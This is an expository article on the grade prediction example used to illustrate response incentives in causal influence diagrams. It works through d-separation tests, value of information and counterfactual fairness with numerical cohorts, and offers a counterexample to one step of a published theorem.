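# The grade prediction example: response incentives and counterfactual fairness

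## The example and its causal diagram

The grade prediction example is a hypothetical case in the study of fairness in machine learning. To decide which applicants to admit, a university trains a model to predict the grades they would earn as students. The model receives two inputs for each applicant, gender and high school. The university wants accurate predictions, and it also wants the model not to treat students differently because of their gender or race, which are the sensitive attributes in this case. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used the example in *Agent Incentives* to illustrate a method for working out, from a diagram of causes and effects, which facts about a student the most accurate model will respond to.

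In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, race is more of a concern than gender, even though the model receives gender as an input and never receives race. Under their assumptions about the imaginary students, a model can ignore gender without losing accuracy. But the most accurate model may have to give some students predictions that would have been different had their race been different, because race influences which high school a student attends, and the high school helps to predict the grade.

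Claims like these concern the task that designers set, and they hold for any model that performs the task as well as possible. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) presents this generality as an advantage, because an analyst can judge a whole way of training models without testing each trained model. However, the method assumes that training succeeds, so it does not rule out that a badly trained grade predictor could react to gender for no good reason.

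### The seven variables

The diagram has seven nodes and seven arrows, which form these paths:

- Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy
- High school → Predicted grade → Accuracy
- Gender → Predicted grade

"Education" stands for the quality of the schooling a student received before university, and "grade" for the student's actual result at university. The high school appears on two paths because it affects the student's education and is also one of the model's two inputs. The other input is gender. Accuracy measures how well the predicted grade matches the actual grade, so it depends on both.

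Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that, in a hypothetical group of students, grades depend on the quality of a student's high-school education. They also assume that race affects which high school a student attends, that the high school can affect the quality of the education, and that gender has no effect. They offer no evidence that real students fit this description.

The missing arrows are stronger assumptions than the drawn ones, because an arrow allows a direct effect of any strength, while a missing arrow rules one out. Since no arrow runs from race to education or to grade, race can influence grades only through the school a student attended. That excludes unequal treatment of pupils within one school and biased marking at the university. Gender's only arrow goes to the predicted grade, so men and women in this cohort attend the same schools in the same proportions and do equally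 well. No arrow runs from the predicted grade to the grade, so a poor prediction does not cause a student to do worse. Admission is not in the diagram. The university will use the predictions to choose its students, but the model's score depends only on how well the predictions match the actual grades, and every applicant has a grade to compare with.

### Earlier versions of the example

The example had two predecessors, in papers that share some authors. In 2019 Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg published a preprint with graphical tests for when a decision-maker would gain from observing or controlling a variable. Their fairness example was the dispute over sex discrimination in admissions at Berkeley. The January 2020 version of the preprint by Carey and colleagues used an invented example, a model that estimates a driver's risk of a car accident.

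The accident model receives a driver's marital status and home address. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded, but not how many happen. Age affects how many accidents happen, but the model receives neither age nor anything that depends on it. Marital status affects nothing else in the diagram. Carey and colleagues concluded that, of race, age and marital status, an optimal model could have an incentive to respond only to race. Address corresponds to high school in the later grade prediction example, and marital status corresponds to gender. Age has no counterpart there.

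The grade example is harder to condemn as unfair than the accident example. The high school a student attends affects what they learn, so a model that uses it reflects a real influence on their later performance. The address helps the accident model only because the records are skewed by neighbourhood, so the model gains accuracy by reproducing a fault in its data.

*Agent Incentives*, which merges material from the 2019 and 2020 preprints, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021 with grade prediction as its fairness example. A March 2021 revision of the 2020 preprint still used the accident model. A later revision changed the title to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, added Chris van Merwijk as an author and adopted the grade prediction example.

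### Functions, noise and interventions

A graph alone does not settle what would have happened to a particular student had their race been different. For that Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal model, a tool they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function from its direct causes and an independent noise term. For the grade example, leaving the predicted grade aside for a moment, the functions are:

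- Race = f_R(ε_R)
- Gender = f_G(ε_G)
- High school = f_H(Race, ε_H)
- Education = f_E(High school, ε_E)
- Grade = f_Y(Education, ε_Y)
- Accuracy = f_U(Predicted grade, Grade, ε_U)

Each ε is a noise term for whatever the model leaves out, such as a family's preference for a certain school or a student's luck in an exam. All the randomness comes from these terms, so once their values are given, the functions determine everything else about the student.

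The noise terms must also be independent of one another. Suppose family income affected both the choice of school and, through private tutoring, the grade. The noise in the school and grade functions would then be correlated, and the model would be wrong for the cohort. An analyst would have to add income as a separate variable.

An intervention, written do(X = x), forces the variable X to take the value x by replacing its function with the constant x. Every other function and all the noise stay the same. Everitt and colleagues write W_x for the value that another variable W takes under this intervention.

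A made-up cohort shows how this works for individuals. It has two racial groups of equal size, A and B, and two high schools, North and South. The noise term for high school sorts applicants into three types. One fifth would attend North whatever their race, and one fifth would attend South whatever their race. The other three fifths would attend North if they were in group A and South if they were in group B, perhaps because of where the two groups live. As a result, 80% of group A attends North, compared with 20% of group B.

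Suppose we apply do(Race = B) to an applicant from group A who attends North. If the applicant would attend North regardless of race, nothing else changes. If the applicant belongs to the large third type, the school switches to South. The model then recomputes the applicant's education from South and the original noise, and then recomputes the grade. The intervention therefore has a definite result for each person, and that result can differ between two people whose records look the same.

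Intervening on a variable is different from learning its value. Learning that an applicant attended North raises the probability that the applicant belongs to group A from 50% to 80%. But the intervention do(High school = North), which sends every applicant to North, still leaves half of them in each racial group, because an intervention can affect only variables downstream of it in the diagram.

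### The decision, the utility and the policy

None of the listed functions computes the predicted grade, because the decision-maker chooses it. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are marked as decisions and some as utilities that the decision-maker maximises. Here the predicted grade is the only decision and accuracy the only utility. The other five nodes are ordinary variables, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes.

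Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict how a machine learning system will behave once optimised for an objective.

Arrows into a decision show what information is available when the decision-maker chooses. The predicted grade has arrows from high school and gender, so those two are its observations. Race counts as unobserved only because it has no such arrow.

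A policy is the rule by which the predictor turns what it observes, and possibly a random draw, into a predicted grade:

Predicted grade = π(High school, Gender, ε_D)

The noise term ε_D supplies the random draw, so two applicants with the same school and gender can receive different predictions. Training the model means searching for a good π. Choosing π counts as a single decision, even though the university then applies it to thousands of people. Everitt and colleagues' results cover only diagrams with one decision.

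Adding a policy π fills the gap in the list of functions and gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which we can intervene on race and trace the effects. No policy can take race as an input, but race can still affect the prediction through school. Suppose π predicts higher grades for applicants from North than for those from South. For the applicants in the made-up cohort whose school depends on their race, do(Race = B) then changes the school from North to South, which lowers the predicted grade.

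An optimal policy has the highest expected utility, which here means the highest expected accuracy. Everitt and colleagues do not specify how accuracy is measured. If it were negative squared error, the best prediction for each school would be the average grade of its former pupils. If a prediction scored one point for an exact match and zero otherwise, the best prediction would be their most common grade.

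Several policies may be optimal, because predictions can tie. If two grades are tied as the most common among former pupils of North, then under the exact-hit measure a policy could predict one of them for men and the other for women and still be optimal. An optimal predictor therefore does not need to use gender, though some optimal predictors might.

A diagram leaves all these functions and probabilities unspecified. An analyst who fills them in gets what Everitt and colleagues call a structural causal influence model, and many such models are compatible with the same diagram. The high school's effect on education can be large in one model and absent in another. The graph alone is enough to tell whether a given incentive is possible in at least one of these models.

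### Why the arrows must be causal

Statisticians also use graphs of this kind to summarise probabilities, without claiming what causes what. Such a graph is not enough to determine whether a predictor responds to race, because two graphs can represent the same probabilities but imply different effects of interventions. Those effects matter here because a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on that variable.

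Everitt and colleagues demonstrate this with two small diagrams. In the first, which they take to be the true one, an arrow runs from a variable Y, which is either 0 or 1, to a variable X. In the second, the arrow runs from X to Y. Both diagrams give the same joint probabilities for all the variables under any policy the decision-maker adopts, but only the first shows that Y can have a response incentive. In the second, changing Y cannot affect the decision.

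The same reversal is possible in the grade example. In the made-up cohort, 40% of all applicants are in group A and attended North, 10% are in group A and attended South, 10% are in group B and attended North, and 40% are in group B and attended South. If we reverse the arrow between race and high school, so that school causes race, we get the same four percentages when half the applicants attend each school and group A makes up 80% of those at North and 20% of those at South. A model trained on data from either world would learn the same rule and reach the same accuracy. But in the reversed world, do(Race = B) doesn't change the school and so doesn't change the prediction, which means that no policy responds to race.

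The reversed diagram is easy to dismiss because nobody believes that schools determine their pupils' race. But a more plausible diagram has the same effect. Suppose that the parents' race determines the child's race and also, through housing, the child's school, and that no arrow connects the child's race and school. With suitable numbers, this diagram gives the same four percentages, and an intervention on the child's race alone would again change neither the school nor the predicted grade. Nobody could distinguish this world from the one that Everitt and colleagues describe using only data on applicants' race, schools and grades.

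Earlier work on influence diagrams by David Heckerman and Ross Shachter used a weaker standard, which requires a causal reading only for what lies downstream of the decision. In the grade example, only accuracy is downstream of the predicted grade, so the weaker standard doesn't require the most important arrow, from race to high school, to be causal. Everitt and colleagues therefore require every arrow to be causal. They make an exception for the value of information, meaning whether the predictor would score better if it were allowed to observe another variable. This depends only on probabilities, and their results about it also hold for non-causal diagrams. A later overview by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, *Incentives from a causal perspective*, also reports that some incentives can be identified only in a causal model.

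Someone therefore has to know the causal structure before using the method. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but say that the designers' own choices often determine much of the structure. In the grade example, the university determines four of the seven arrows by choosing which inputs the model receives and by scoring its predictions against grades. The other three arrows, from race to high school, from high school to education and from education to grade, are claims about schools and students, and the result about race depends on all three.

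## Response incentives: what every optimal predictor must react to

The definitions are easiest to follow with numbers, so here is one model that fits the diagram. Every variable is either 0 or 1, and half the applicants have each race and each gender. The other functions are:

- High school equals race, except that noise flips it with probability 1/4.
- Education equals high school, except that noise flips it with probability 0.1.
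- Grade equals education, except that noise flips it with probability 0.125.
- Accuracy is 1 if the predicted grade equals the grade, and 0 otherwise.

A student's grade matches their school if neither of the last two flips happens, which has probability 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875, or if both happen, which has probability 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125, for a total of 0.8. A predictor that sees the school therefore does best by predicting 1 for students of school 1 and 0 for students of school 0, and it is right 80% of the time. Without the school, it can be right only 50% of the time, because the two grades are equally common and gender is independent of grade.

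### Materiality

An observation is material if taking it away would lower the best attainable expected utility. Everitt and colleagues, who take the concept from Shachter, write V* for that best attainable value. The observation X is then material if

V*(without the arrow from X to the decision) < V*(with the arrow)

In the numerical model, the high school is material because the best accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.5 without it. Gender is not material, because the best accuracy is 0.8 with or without it.

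Materiality applies only to variables that the predictor observes, so it doesn't apply to race. Everitt and colleagues extend it to unobserved variables in two ways, through value of information and response incentives, which give different results for race.

### The definition of a response incentive

A policy responds to a variable X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of all the noise terms for which

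D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

Here D(ε) is the policy's decision when the noise takes the values ε, and D_x(ε) is its decision with the same noise after the intervention. In the grade example, ε describes one applicant, and D(ε) and D_x(ε) are that applicant's predicted grades without and with the intervention. The policy responds to X if the prediction changes for at least one applicant. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X.

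An applicant of race 0 whose school noise does not cause a flip attends school 0, and the best policy predicts a grade of 0. Under do(Race = 1), with the same noise, the applicant attends school 1 and the prediction becomes 1, so this policy responds to race. It is the only optimal policy in the model, because the opposite prediction for either school would be right only 20% of the time. Race therefore has a response incentive. Gender has none, since the policy gives the same prediction to men and women from the same school.

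The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the intervention can change the decision without changing the rule behind it. Everitt and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. The university runs its existing model on an applicant whose race, and whatever follows from it, is different, rather than retraining the model for a world in which everyone has race 1.

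A variable has a response incentive only if every optimal policy responds to it. When grades are tied, as in the earlier case of North, some optimal policies respond to gender, but gender has no response incentive because another optimal policy ignores it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, loosely describes the variables with a response incentive as those that influence the optimal agent's decisions, as if there were only one optimal agent.

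Later work varies the definition slightly. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) compares the probability of each decision, given the noise, with and without the intervention. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), extends the definition to sets of variables and to interventions that replace a variable's function with another function instead of a constant.

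When observations duplicate each other, a set of them can have a response incentive even if no single one does. If the university gives its model both the name and the official code of an applicant's school, and neither record ever contains an error, one optimal policy uses only the name and another uses only the code. Neither record therefore has a response incentive by itself, but the pair does, because every optimal policy must use at least one of them. Race also has a response incentive, because changing an applicant's race changes the school and therefore both records.

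### Models that have the incentive and diagrams that admit it

A response incentive is a property of a particular model, with all its functions and probabilities specified. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if at least one compatible model has it. Everitt and colleagues' graphical results are all about what a diagram admits, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a particular model has the incentive.

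The diagram alone doesn't guarantee a response incentive on race, because the incentive also depends on the numbers. Suppose half the applicants attend each school, and 80% of the pupils of school 1 get a grade of 1, compared with 60% of the pupils of school 0. The school still helps to forecast how well an applicant will do. But a predictor that scores a point only for an exact match should predict 1 for everyone, and it will be right 70% of the time whether or not it sees the school. The school is therefore immaterial in this model, and race has no response incentive.

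The result also depends on how the university measures accuracy. If it allowed fractional predictions and penalised squared error, the best predictions in the same cohort would be 0.8 for one school and 0.6 for the other. Race would then have a response incentive again, although the diagram is the same in all these cases.

A negative answer is stronger than a positive one, because if a diagram does not admit a response incentive on a variable, no choice of functions, probabilities or accuracy measure that fits the diagram can produce one.

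### Reading the incentive from the diagram

The graphical test first separates the observations that might be useful from those that cannot be. It does this using d-separation, a standard rule for deciding from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain others are known.

The rule concerns paths, which here may follow arrows in either direction. Knowing the middle variable of a chain A → B → C, or of a fork A ← B → C, blocks the path. A collider A → B ← C blocks the path as long as B and everything downstream of B are unknown, but knowing any of them can open it. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated, and neither can provide information about the other.

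An observation X is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from the utility given the decision and all the other observations. In symbols, with Pa_D for the set of observations and U for the utilities downstream of the decision, the condition is

X ⊥ U | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Otherwise X is requisite. For gender, the known variables are the predicted grade and the high school. Two paths lead from gender to accuracy:

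- Gender → Predicted grade → Accuracy
- Gender → Predicted grade ← High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy

The short path is a chain through the predicted grade, which is known, so it is blocked. On the long path, the predicted grade is a collider, so knowing it opens that part of the path. But the long path then runs through the high school, a fork that is also known, which blocks it. Because both paths are blocked, gender is nonrequisite.

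A contrived policy shows the reason for the collider rule. Suppose the model predicts 1 for men from school 1 and for women from school 0, and predicts 0 for everyone else. Someone who knows only that an applicant's prediction is 1 cannot tell which school the applicant attended. If they then learn that the applicant is a man, they can infer that he attended school 1 and that the prediction is probably right. So gender can help someone judge the prediction's accuracy if they know only the prediction, but not if they also know the school.

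For the high school, the known variables are the predicted grade and gender. The path High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy contains neither of them, so it is open, and the high school is requisite.

The test of whether the predictor needs to observe the high school must not condition on the high school itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that a 1999 criterion by Nielsen and Jensen, taken literally, conditions on all the observations, including the one being tested. In the grade example, this would separate the high school from accuracy, so the criterion would miss the one observation that the predictor needs.

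The minimal reduction is the diagram that remains after deleting the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations. Here that means deleting only the arrow from gender to predicted grade. The other six arrows stay, including those that form the path

Race → High school → Predicted grade

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from that variable to the decision. The grade diagram therefore admits response incentives only on race and high school. Gender has no such path because the reduction removes its only arrow. Education and grade had no path to the prediction even before the reduction, because neither they nor anything they affect is an input to the model. If a private tutor improved an applicant's education, for example,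 the predicted grade would stay the same.

In the 2020 preprint, Carey and colleagues stated an equivalent test without the reduced diagram. The test requires a directed path from the variable to some observation, a directed path from the decision to a utility, and an open path between that observation and that utility given the decision and the other observations.

### Why the test works

One half of the proof shows that the incentive is impossible when no path remains, and the other shows that it is possible when a path does.

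One optimal policy that uses only requisite observations is enough to prove the impossibility. If an optimal policy for the grade example treats men and women from the same school differently, we can construct a new policy that gives every applicant the prediction the old one would give a woman from the same school. Gender has no bearing on accuracy once the school and the prediction are known, so the new policy does as well on men as the old one did on women. The old policy cannot have done better on men than on women from the same school, since the university could then have improved it by applying the men's rule to the women. The new policy is therefore also optimal. It ignores gender, and no intervention on gender changes its predictions, so there is no response incentive on gender.

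Diagrams with several nonrequisite observations need one more step, because the new policy must ignore all of them at once. The school's name and code show why this step is needed. A predictor that has one gains nothing from the other, but dropping both would cut accuracy from 0.8 to 0.5. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by using d-separation. They prove that if each observation is d-separated from utility given all the rest, the observations are also jointly d-separated from it. The name and code both count as requisite because a diagram cannot show that the records are free of errors.

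To prove the other half, Everitt and colleagues take any surviving path and construct a model in which every optimal policy must respond. Losing the information has to change the best decision in this model, because an open path alone does not guarantee a response incentive. Carey notes that variables joined by an open path are statistically dependent in almost all models, but the cohort with grade rates of 80% and 60% had such a dependence and no response incentive.

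In the grade example, the construction uses variables that take the values −1, 0 and 1. Race is always 1. High school is race multiplied by a noise term that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Education equals high school, grade equals education, and accuracy is the predicted grade multiplied by the grade. Predicting the value of high school gives the maximum accuracy of 1 for every applicant.

Under do(Race = 0), the high school becomes 0 for everyone, so it no longer distinguishes applicants. Whatever the model predicts, its predictions will be unrelated to the grades applicants had before the intervention. The product of the two therefore averages 0, whereas it averaged 1 with the original predictions. So under every optimal policy, the intervention must change some applicant's prediction.

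In more complex diagrams, an observation may be linked to utility only through colliders that other observations open. The constructed model then encodes the answer as a product of signs spread across the observations. The predictor has to multiply all the signs to recover the answer, and if even one is missing, it can do no better than chance.

These models are built for the proof and are not meant to be realistic. In the grade model, everyone has the same race. But the numerical model at the start of this section also has a response incentive on race, and its proportions could occur in a real cohort, so the result for the grade example does not depend on the artificial model.

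### Responding to race without needing to see it

A variable has value of information if it would be material once the predictor could observe it. We can test this for race by adding an arrow from race to predicted grade and checking whether race is then a requisite observation. It is not, because the only route from race to the grade passes through the high school, which the predictor already observes. So race has no value of information in any model that fits the diagram.

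Adding race leaves the best accuracy at 0.8, because pupils at the same school have the same chance of each grade whatever their race.

If the arrow from high school to predicted grade is deleted, the predictor's only input is gender, which does not depend on race, so no intervention on race can change its output. But knowing race would now improve its predictions. An applicant of race 1 has a 3/4 chance of having attended school 1, where 80% get a grade of 1, and a 1/4 chance of having attended school 0, where 20% do. A predictor with race as an input would do best to predict 1 for this applicant, which would be correct with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The calculation for race 0 is the same.

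| | High school observed | High school removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy without race | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Best accuracy with race added | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Does race have value of information? | No | Yes |
| Does race have a response incentive? | Yes | No |

The results reverse because the school both makes direct knowledge of race redundant and lets race influence the prediction. Without the school, knowing race would improve the prediction, but race would have no way to affect it.

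Education and grade also have value of information but no response incentive, even when the predictor sees the school. If it could observe an applicant's education, its accuracy would rise from 0.8 to 0.875, and if it could observe the grade, it would never be wrong. Carey and colleagues introduced response incentives partly because of cases like this, objecting that value of information, the older concept, which they call an observation incentive, overstates what shapes a decision-maker's policy. A pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair would still benefit from knowing the altitude, but no policy available to the pilot can respond to it.

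### What the diagram leaves open

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graphical test, which gives only a yes-or-no answer, cannot compare the strength of different incentives. In the numerical model, race can have a response incentive even when knowing the school barely improves accuracy. Suppose that education matches the school with probability 0.51 instead of 0.9. The grade then matches the school with probability 0.5075, so using the school improves accuracy by less than one percentage point. Race still has a response incentive, and the only optimal policy still predicts purely by school. A predictor that ignored the school would be almost as accurate and would not respond to race at all.

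The diagram also doesn't determine how many applicants would get a different prediction if their race were different. In the numerical model all of them would, because changing an applicant's race always changes the school. Suppose instead that half the applicants would attend the school matching their race, a quarter would attend school 0 regardless of race, and a quarter would attend school 1 regardless. Three quarters of each racial group would still attend the matching school, so the university's data would look the same. Race would still have a response incentive, but only half the applicants would get a different prediction if their race were different.

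In the numerical model, a badly trained predictor can still respond to gender, even though gender has no response incentive. For example, a predictor that uses school for men but predicts 1 for every woman is right 65% of the time. The university could raise that accuracy to 80% by using school for women too.

The original numerical model supports a broader conclusion about race than the diagram does. In that model, any predictor that is right more than half the time must respond to race, because a predictor that does not respond to race has to ignore the school, and no predictor that ignores the school is more accurate than a coin toss.

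## Counterfactual fairness and the theorem that links the two

If race has a response incentive, every optimal predictor gives some applicants a different prediction when their race changes. To decide whether that is unfair, Everitt and colleagues use a definition from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017). Under this definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

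### The definition

Kusner and colleagues write A for the sensitive attribute, X for everything else observed about a person, U for the noise and Ŷ for the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x, a and y, and every other value a' that A could take,

P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a'(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the distribution of predictions for people with record x and attribute a. The right side is the distribution for the same people had their attribute been a'.

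Everitt and colleagues restate this for policies. With pa for the values of the predictor's observations, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to A if

P(D_a' = d | pa, a) = P(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every pair of values a and a', and every pa that can occur together with a. Their version infers a person's noise only from the sensitive attribute and the predictor's own inputs, whereas Kusner and colleagues use everything on record. In the grade example, both versions use race, so an auditor needs to know each applicant's race even though the predictor never sees it.

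Kusner and colleagues compute the counterfactual side in three steps, which they take from Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what is known about the person.
2. Action: replace the function for A with the new value a'.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream of A, using the inferred noise.

In the numerical model, noise flips the school with probability 1/4. For an applicant of race 0 at school 0, we can infer by abduction that no flip occurred. Setting race to 1 therefore changes the best policy's prediction from 0 to 1 with certainty, so the policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to race. It is counterfactually fair with respect to gender because it does not respond to gender.

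The same policy passes a simpler test, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness and which requires that the predictor not use the sensitive attribute as an input. Two applicants from the same school always get the same prediction, whatever their races. Counterfactual fairness instead compares each applicant's prediction with the one they would have received had their race been different, in which case they might have gone to a different school.

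Leaving out the protected attribute can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents, and members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges that group. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race subtracts the influence of race on colour, so its predictions are counterfactually fair.

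### Identical data, different counterfactuals

The certainty about the applicant at school 0 came from an assumption about how the noise works. In the earlier variant that produces the same data, school depends on race for only half the applicants, while a quarter always attend school 0 and a quarter always attend school 1.

An applicant of race 0 at school 0 could now belong to the half whose school follows race or to the quarter who always attend school 0. The probability that they belong to the first group is (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, so the probability that their prediction would have been different is also 2/3, down from 1.

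The change is larger for an applicant of race 0 at school 1. Under the flipping mechanism, this applicant would have gone to school 0 if their race had been 1, and the prediction would have fallen. Under the new mechanism, they would still have gone to school 1.

| Applicant | Probability of a different prediction if noise flips the school | Probability if the school follows race for half the applicants |
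|---|---|---|
| Race matches school | 1 | 2/3 |
| Race does not match school | 1 | 0 |

The university could not determine which mechanism is real from any amount of data on race, schools and grades. Even in an imaginary experiment that assigned race at random, three quarters of each group would attend the matching school under both mechanisms. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are usually unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

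The data set some limits. Let c be the share of applicants whose school would match their race whichever race they were. Three quarters of race 1 attend school 1, so a share 3/4 − c must attend school 1 whatever their race. By the same reasoning, a share 3/4 − c must attend school 0 whatever their race. These three shares cannot add up to more than 1, so c is at least 1/2. For an applicant whose race matches their school, the probability of a different prediction is c / (3/4), so it is at least 2/3. For an applicant whose race does not match, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Every mechanism that fits the diagram and these data therefore makes the predictor unfair, but how unfair it is, and to which applicants, depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

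### Demographic parity

It would be convenient if a criterion that needs only data could replace the counterfactual one. The obvious candidate is demographic parity, which requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

P(D = d | A = a) = P(D = d | A = a')

In the numerical model, the best policy predicts a 1 for 75% of race 1 and 25% of race 0, so it violates demographic parity as well as counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, disagreed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, arguing that neither criterion implies the other in general.

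Rosenblatt and Witter are right about one direction, that a counterfactually fair predictor in the grade diagram must give both racial groups the same distribution of predictions. Under such a predictor, the applicants of race 0 would have received the same distribution of predictions had they been of race 1. Nothing in the diagram causes race, so the two groups have the same distribution of noise, and the applicants of race 0 would then have had the same distribution of predictions as the actual applicants of race 1.

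This argument fails if race and school share a cause. In the earlier diagram where the parents' race determines both the child's race and the child's school, a predictor based on school is counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race. But one group still attends North far more often than the other, so demographic parity does not hold. Kusner and colleagues would attribute this to the choice of sensitive attribute. They argue that a set of sensitive attributes should normally include the causes of each attribute in it, so if race is sensitive, the mother's race should be too.

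The other direction fails even in the original grade diagram. Suppose noise flips the school with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4. Half of each racial group now attends each school, so a predictor based on school satisfies demographic parity. Its accuracy is still 80%. Yet every applicant would have attended the other school and received the other prediction if their race had been different. A different causal model, in which race has no effect on schooling, would produce exactly the same data, and the predictor would be counterfactually fair under that model.

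Kusner and colleagues had warned that a constraint on averages could be satisfied even if half the population suffered strong discrimination and the other half benefited from it. That happens here, since half the applicants would have received a higher prediction if their race had been different, and the other half a lower one.

Making this predictor counterfactually fair would not be trivial. Even with race as an extra input, a fair predictor could use only whether the noise flipped the school, because only that stays the same when race changes. This information alone does not indicate which school the applicant attended, so no fair predictor could be more accurate than a coin toss.

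Silva gives a similar counterexample with continuous scores. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and the predictor measures how far a person's score is from their group's mean, in units of that group's spread. The predictions then have the same distribution in both groups. Whether they are counterfactually fair depends on whether each person would have been equally far above or below the mean in the other group, measured the same way. Nobody can observe this, because each person belongs to only one group.

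According to Silva, Rosenblatt and Witter go wrong when they estimate hidden variables from a predictor's output and then treat the estimates as the real causes. He accepts that demographic parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, for example if a person's score is a group effect plus a personal term that would be the same in either group. But if the personal term could differ between groups, the data could look the same and the result would fail. The result therefore depends on an untestable assumption that isn't part of the formula for demographic parity.

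### From possible to incentivised unfairness

Kusner and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not downstream of the sensitive attribute. Intervening on the attribute cannot change these variables, so it cannot change the prediction. A predictor can therefore be counterfactually unfair only if the attribute is an ancestor of the prediction, meaning that a path of arrows leads from the attribute to the prediction.

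Race and gender are both ancestors of the predicted grade, so the lemma doesn't rule out unfairness with respect to either. A predictor could be unfair with respect to gender by marking down every woman. But the lemma doesn't show whether a university that trains its model for accuracy should expect such unfairness.

Everitt and colleagues state in their Theorem 14 that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Carey and colleagues had stated the equivalent result that a fair optimal policy exists if and only if there is no response incentive.

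The graphical test shows that the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. The theorem then implies that in some models that fit the diagram, including the numerical one, every optimal predictor is unfair with respect to race, while every model that fits it has an optimal predictor that is fair with respect to gender. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the predictor has an incentive to be unfair about race but not about gender.

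Accuracy does not always require unfairness about race, though. In the cohort where the best policy predicts 1 for everyone, that policy is also fair. An optimal predictor can still be unfair about gender if it uses gender to break ties.

### The proof

A policy that never responds to race is always counterfactually fair, because the actual and counterfactual predictions are the same for every applicant. But a single policy can respond to race and still be fair. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin for each applicant. At school 1 it predicts 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and at school 0 it does the reverse. Every applicant has a 50% chance of each prediction, whatever their race, so the policy is counterfactually fair. Yet if changing an applicant's race changes their school while the coin lands the same way, the prediction changes.

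One half of the theorem follows easily. If there is no response incentive on A, some optimal policy does not respond to A, and that policy is counterfactually fair.

For the other half, Everitt and colleagues start with a fair optimal policy π and try to build an optimal policy that does not respond to A. They first show that, for a person with given observations, intervening on A does not change the set of decisions π might make. If a decision were possible only with the intervention or only without it, its probability would be positive in one case and zero in the other, which would violate fairness.

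They then remove the randomness by putting all the decisions in a fixed order and having the new policy always make the first one that π might have made on the same observations. The new policy is still optimal, because an optimal policy never gives positive probability to a decision when a better one is available. In the coin-tossing example, if both grades were equally likely at both schools, the new policy would predict the same grade for everyone.

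The last step of the proof is to conclude that the new policy makes the same decision on a person's actual observations as on the observations the person would have had after the intervention. The policy therefore doesn't respond to A, so there is no response incentive.

### A gap in the last step

The last step does not follow in every model. The counterexample below comes from none of the papers discussed here, but it is small enough to check by hand:

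- B is a fair coin, with values 0 and 1.
- A, the sensitive attribute, equals B.
- W is 0 if A and B are both 0. Otherwise its own noise makes it 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- D is 1 or −1, and the decision-maker observes only W.
- Utility is D × W.

Every optimal policy matches D to W when W is 1 or −1. When W is 0, the utility is 0 whatever the decision, so tossing a fair coin is as good as any other choice. We call the optimal policy that does this the coin-tossing policy.

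The coin-tossing policy is counterfactually fair. A person with A = 0 must have B = 0 and W = 0, so D is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Under do(A = 1), W becomes a random sign and D matches it, so its distribution is unchanged. A person with A = 1 must have B = 1. Under do(A = 0), B is still 1, so W and D stay the same.

Yet every optimal policy responds to A. When A and B are both 0, the policy sets D without information about the sign W would take under do(A = 1). For some noise values, that sign is the opposite of D, so the intervention changes the decision. A therefore has a response incentive even though a fair optimal policy exists, which contradicts the theorem.

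The proof goes wrong because one set of actual observations can lead to several sets of counterfactual ones. A person with W = 0 might have had W = 1 or W = −1. The coin-tossing policy could make either decision in the actual case. It could also make either decision in the counterfactual case if we consider both values of W, but only one if we know that W would have been 1. If the new policy always chooses −1 when W = 0, it still has to choose 1 when W = 1. Carey and colleagues use the same step in their 2020 proof.

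Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter definition of fairness that would close the gap. It requires a person's actual and counterfactual predictions to be equal with probability 1, not just to have the same distribution. If we ignore noise values with probability zero, a policy is fair in this sense exactly when it does not respond to A, and the theorem follows. The coin-tossing policy does not meet this definition, because half the people with A = 0 would have received a different decision if A had been different. Kusner and colleagues prefer the original version, partly because they doubt that independent randomness in a prediction is unfair.

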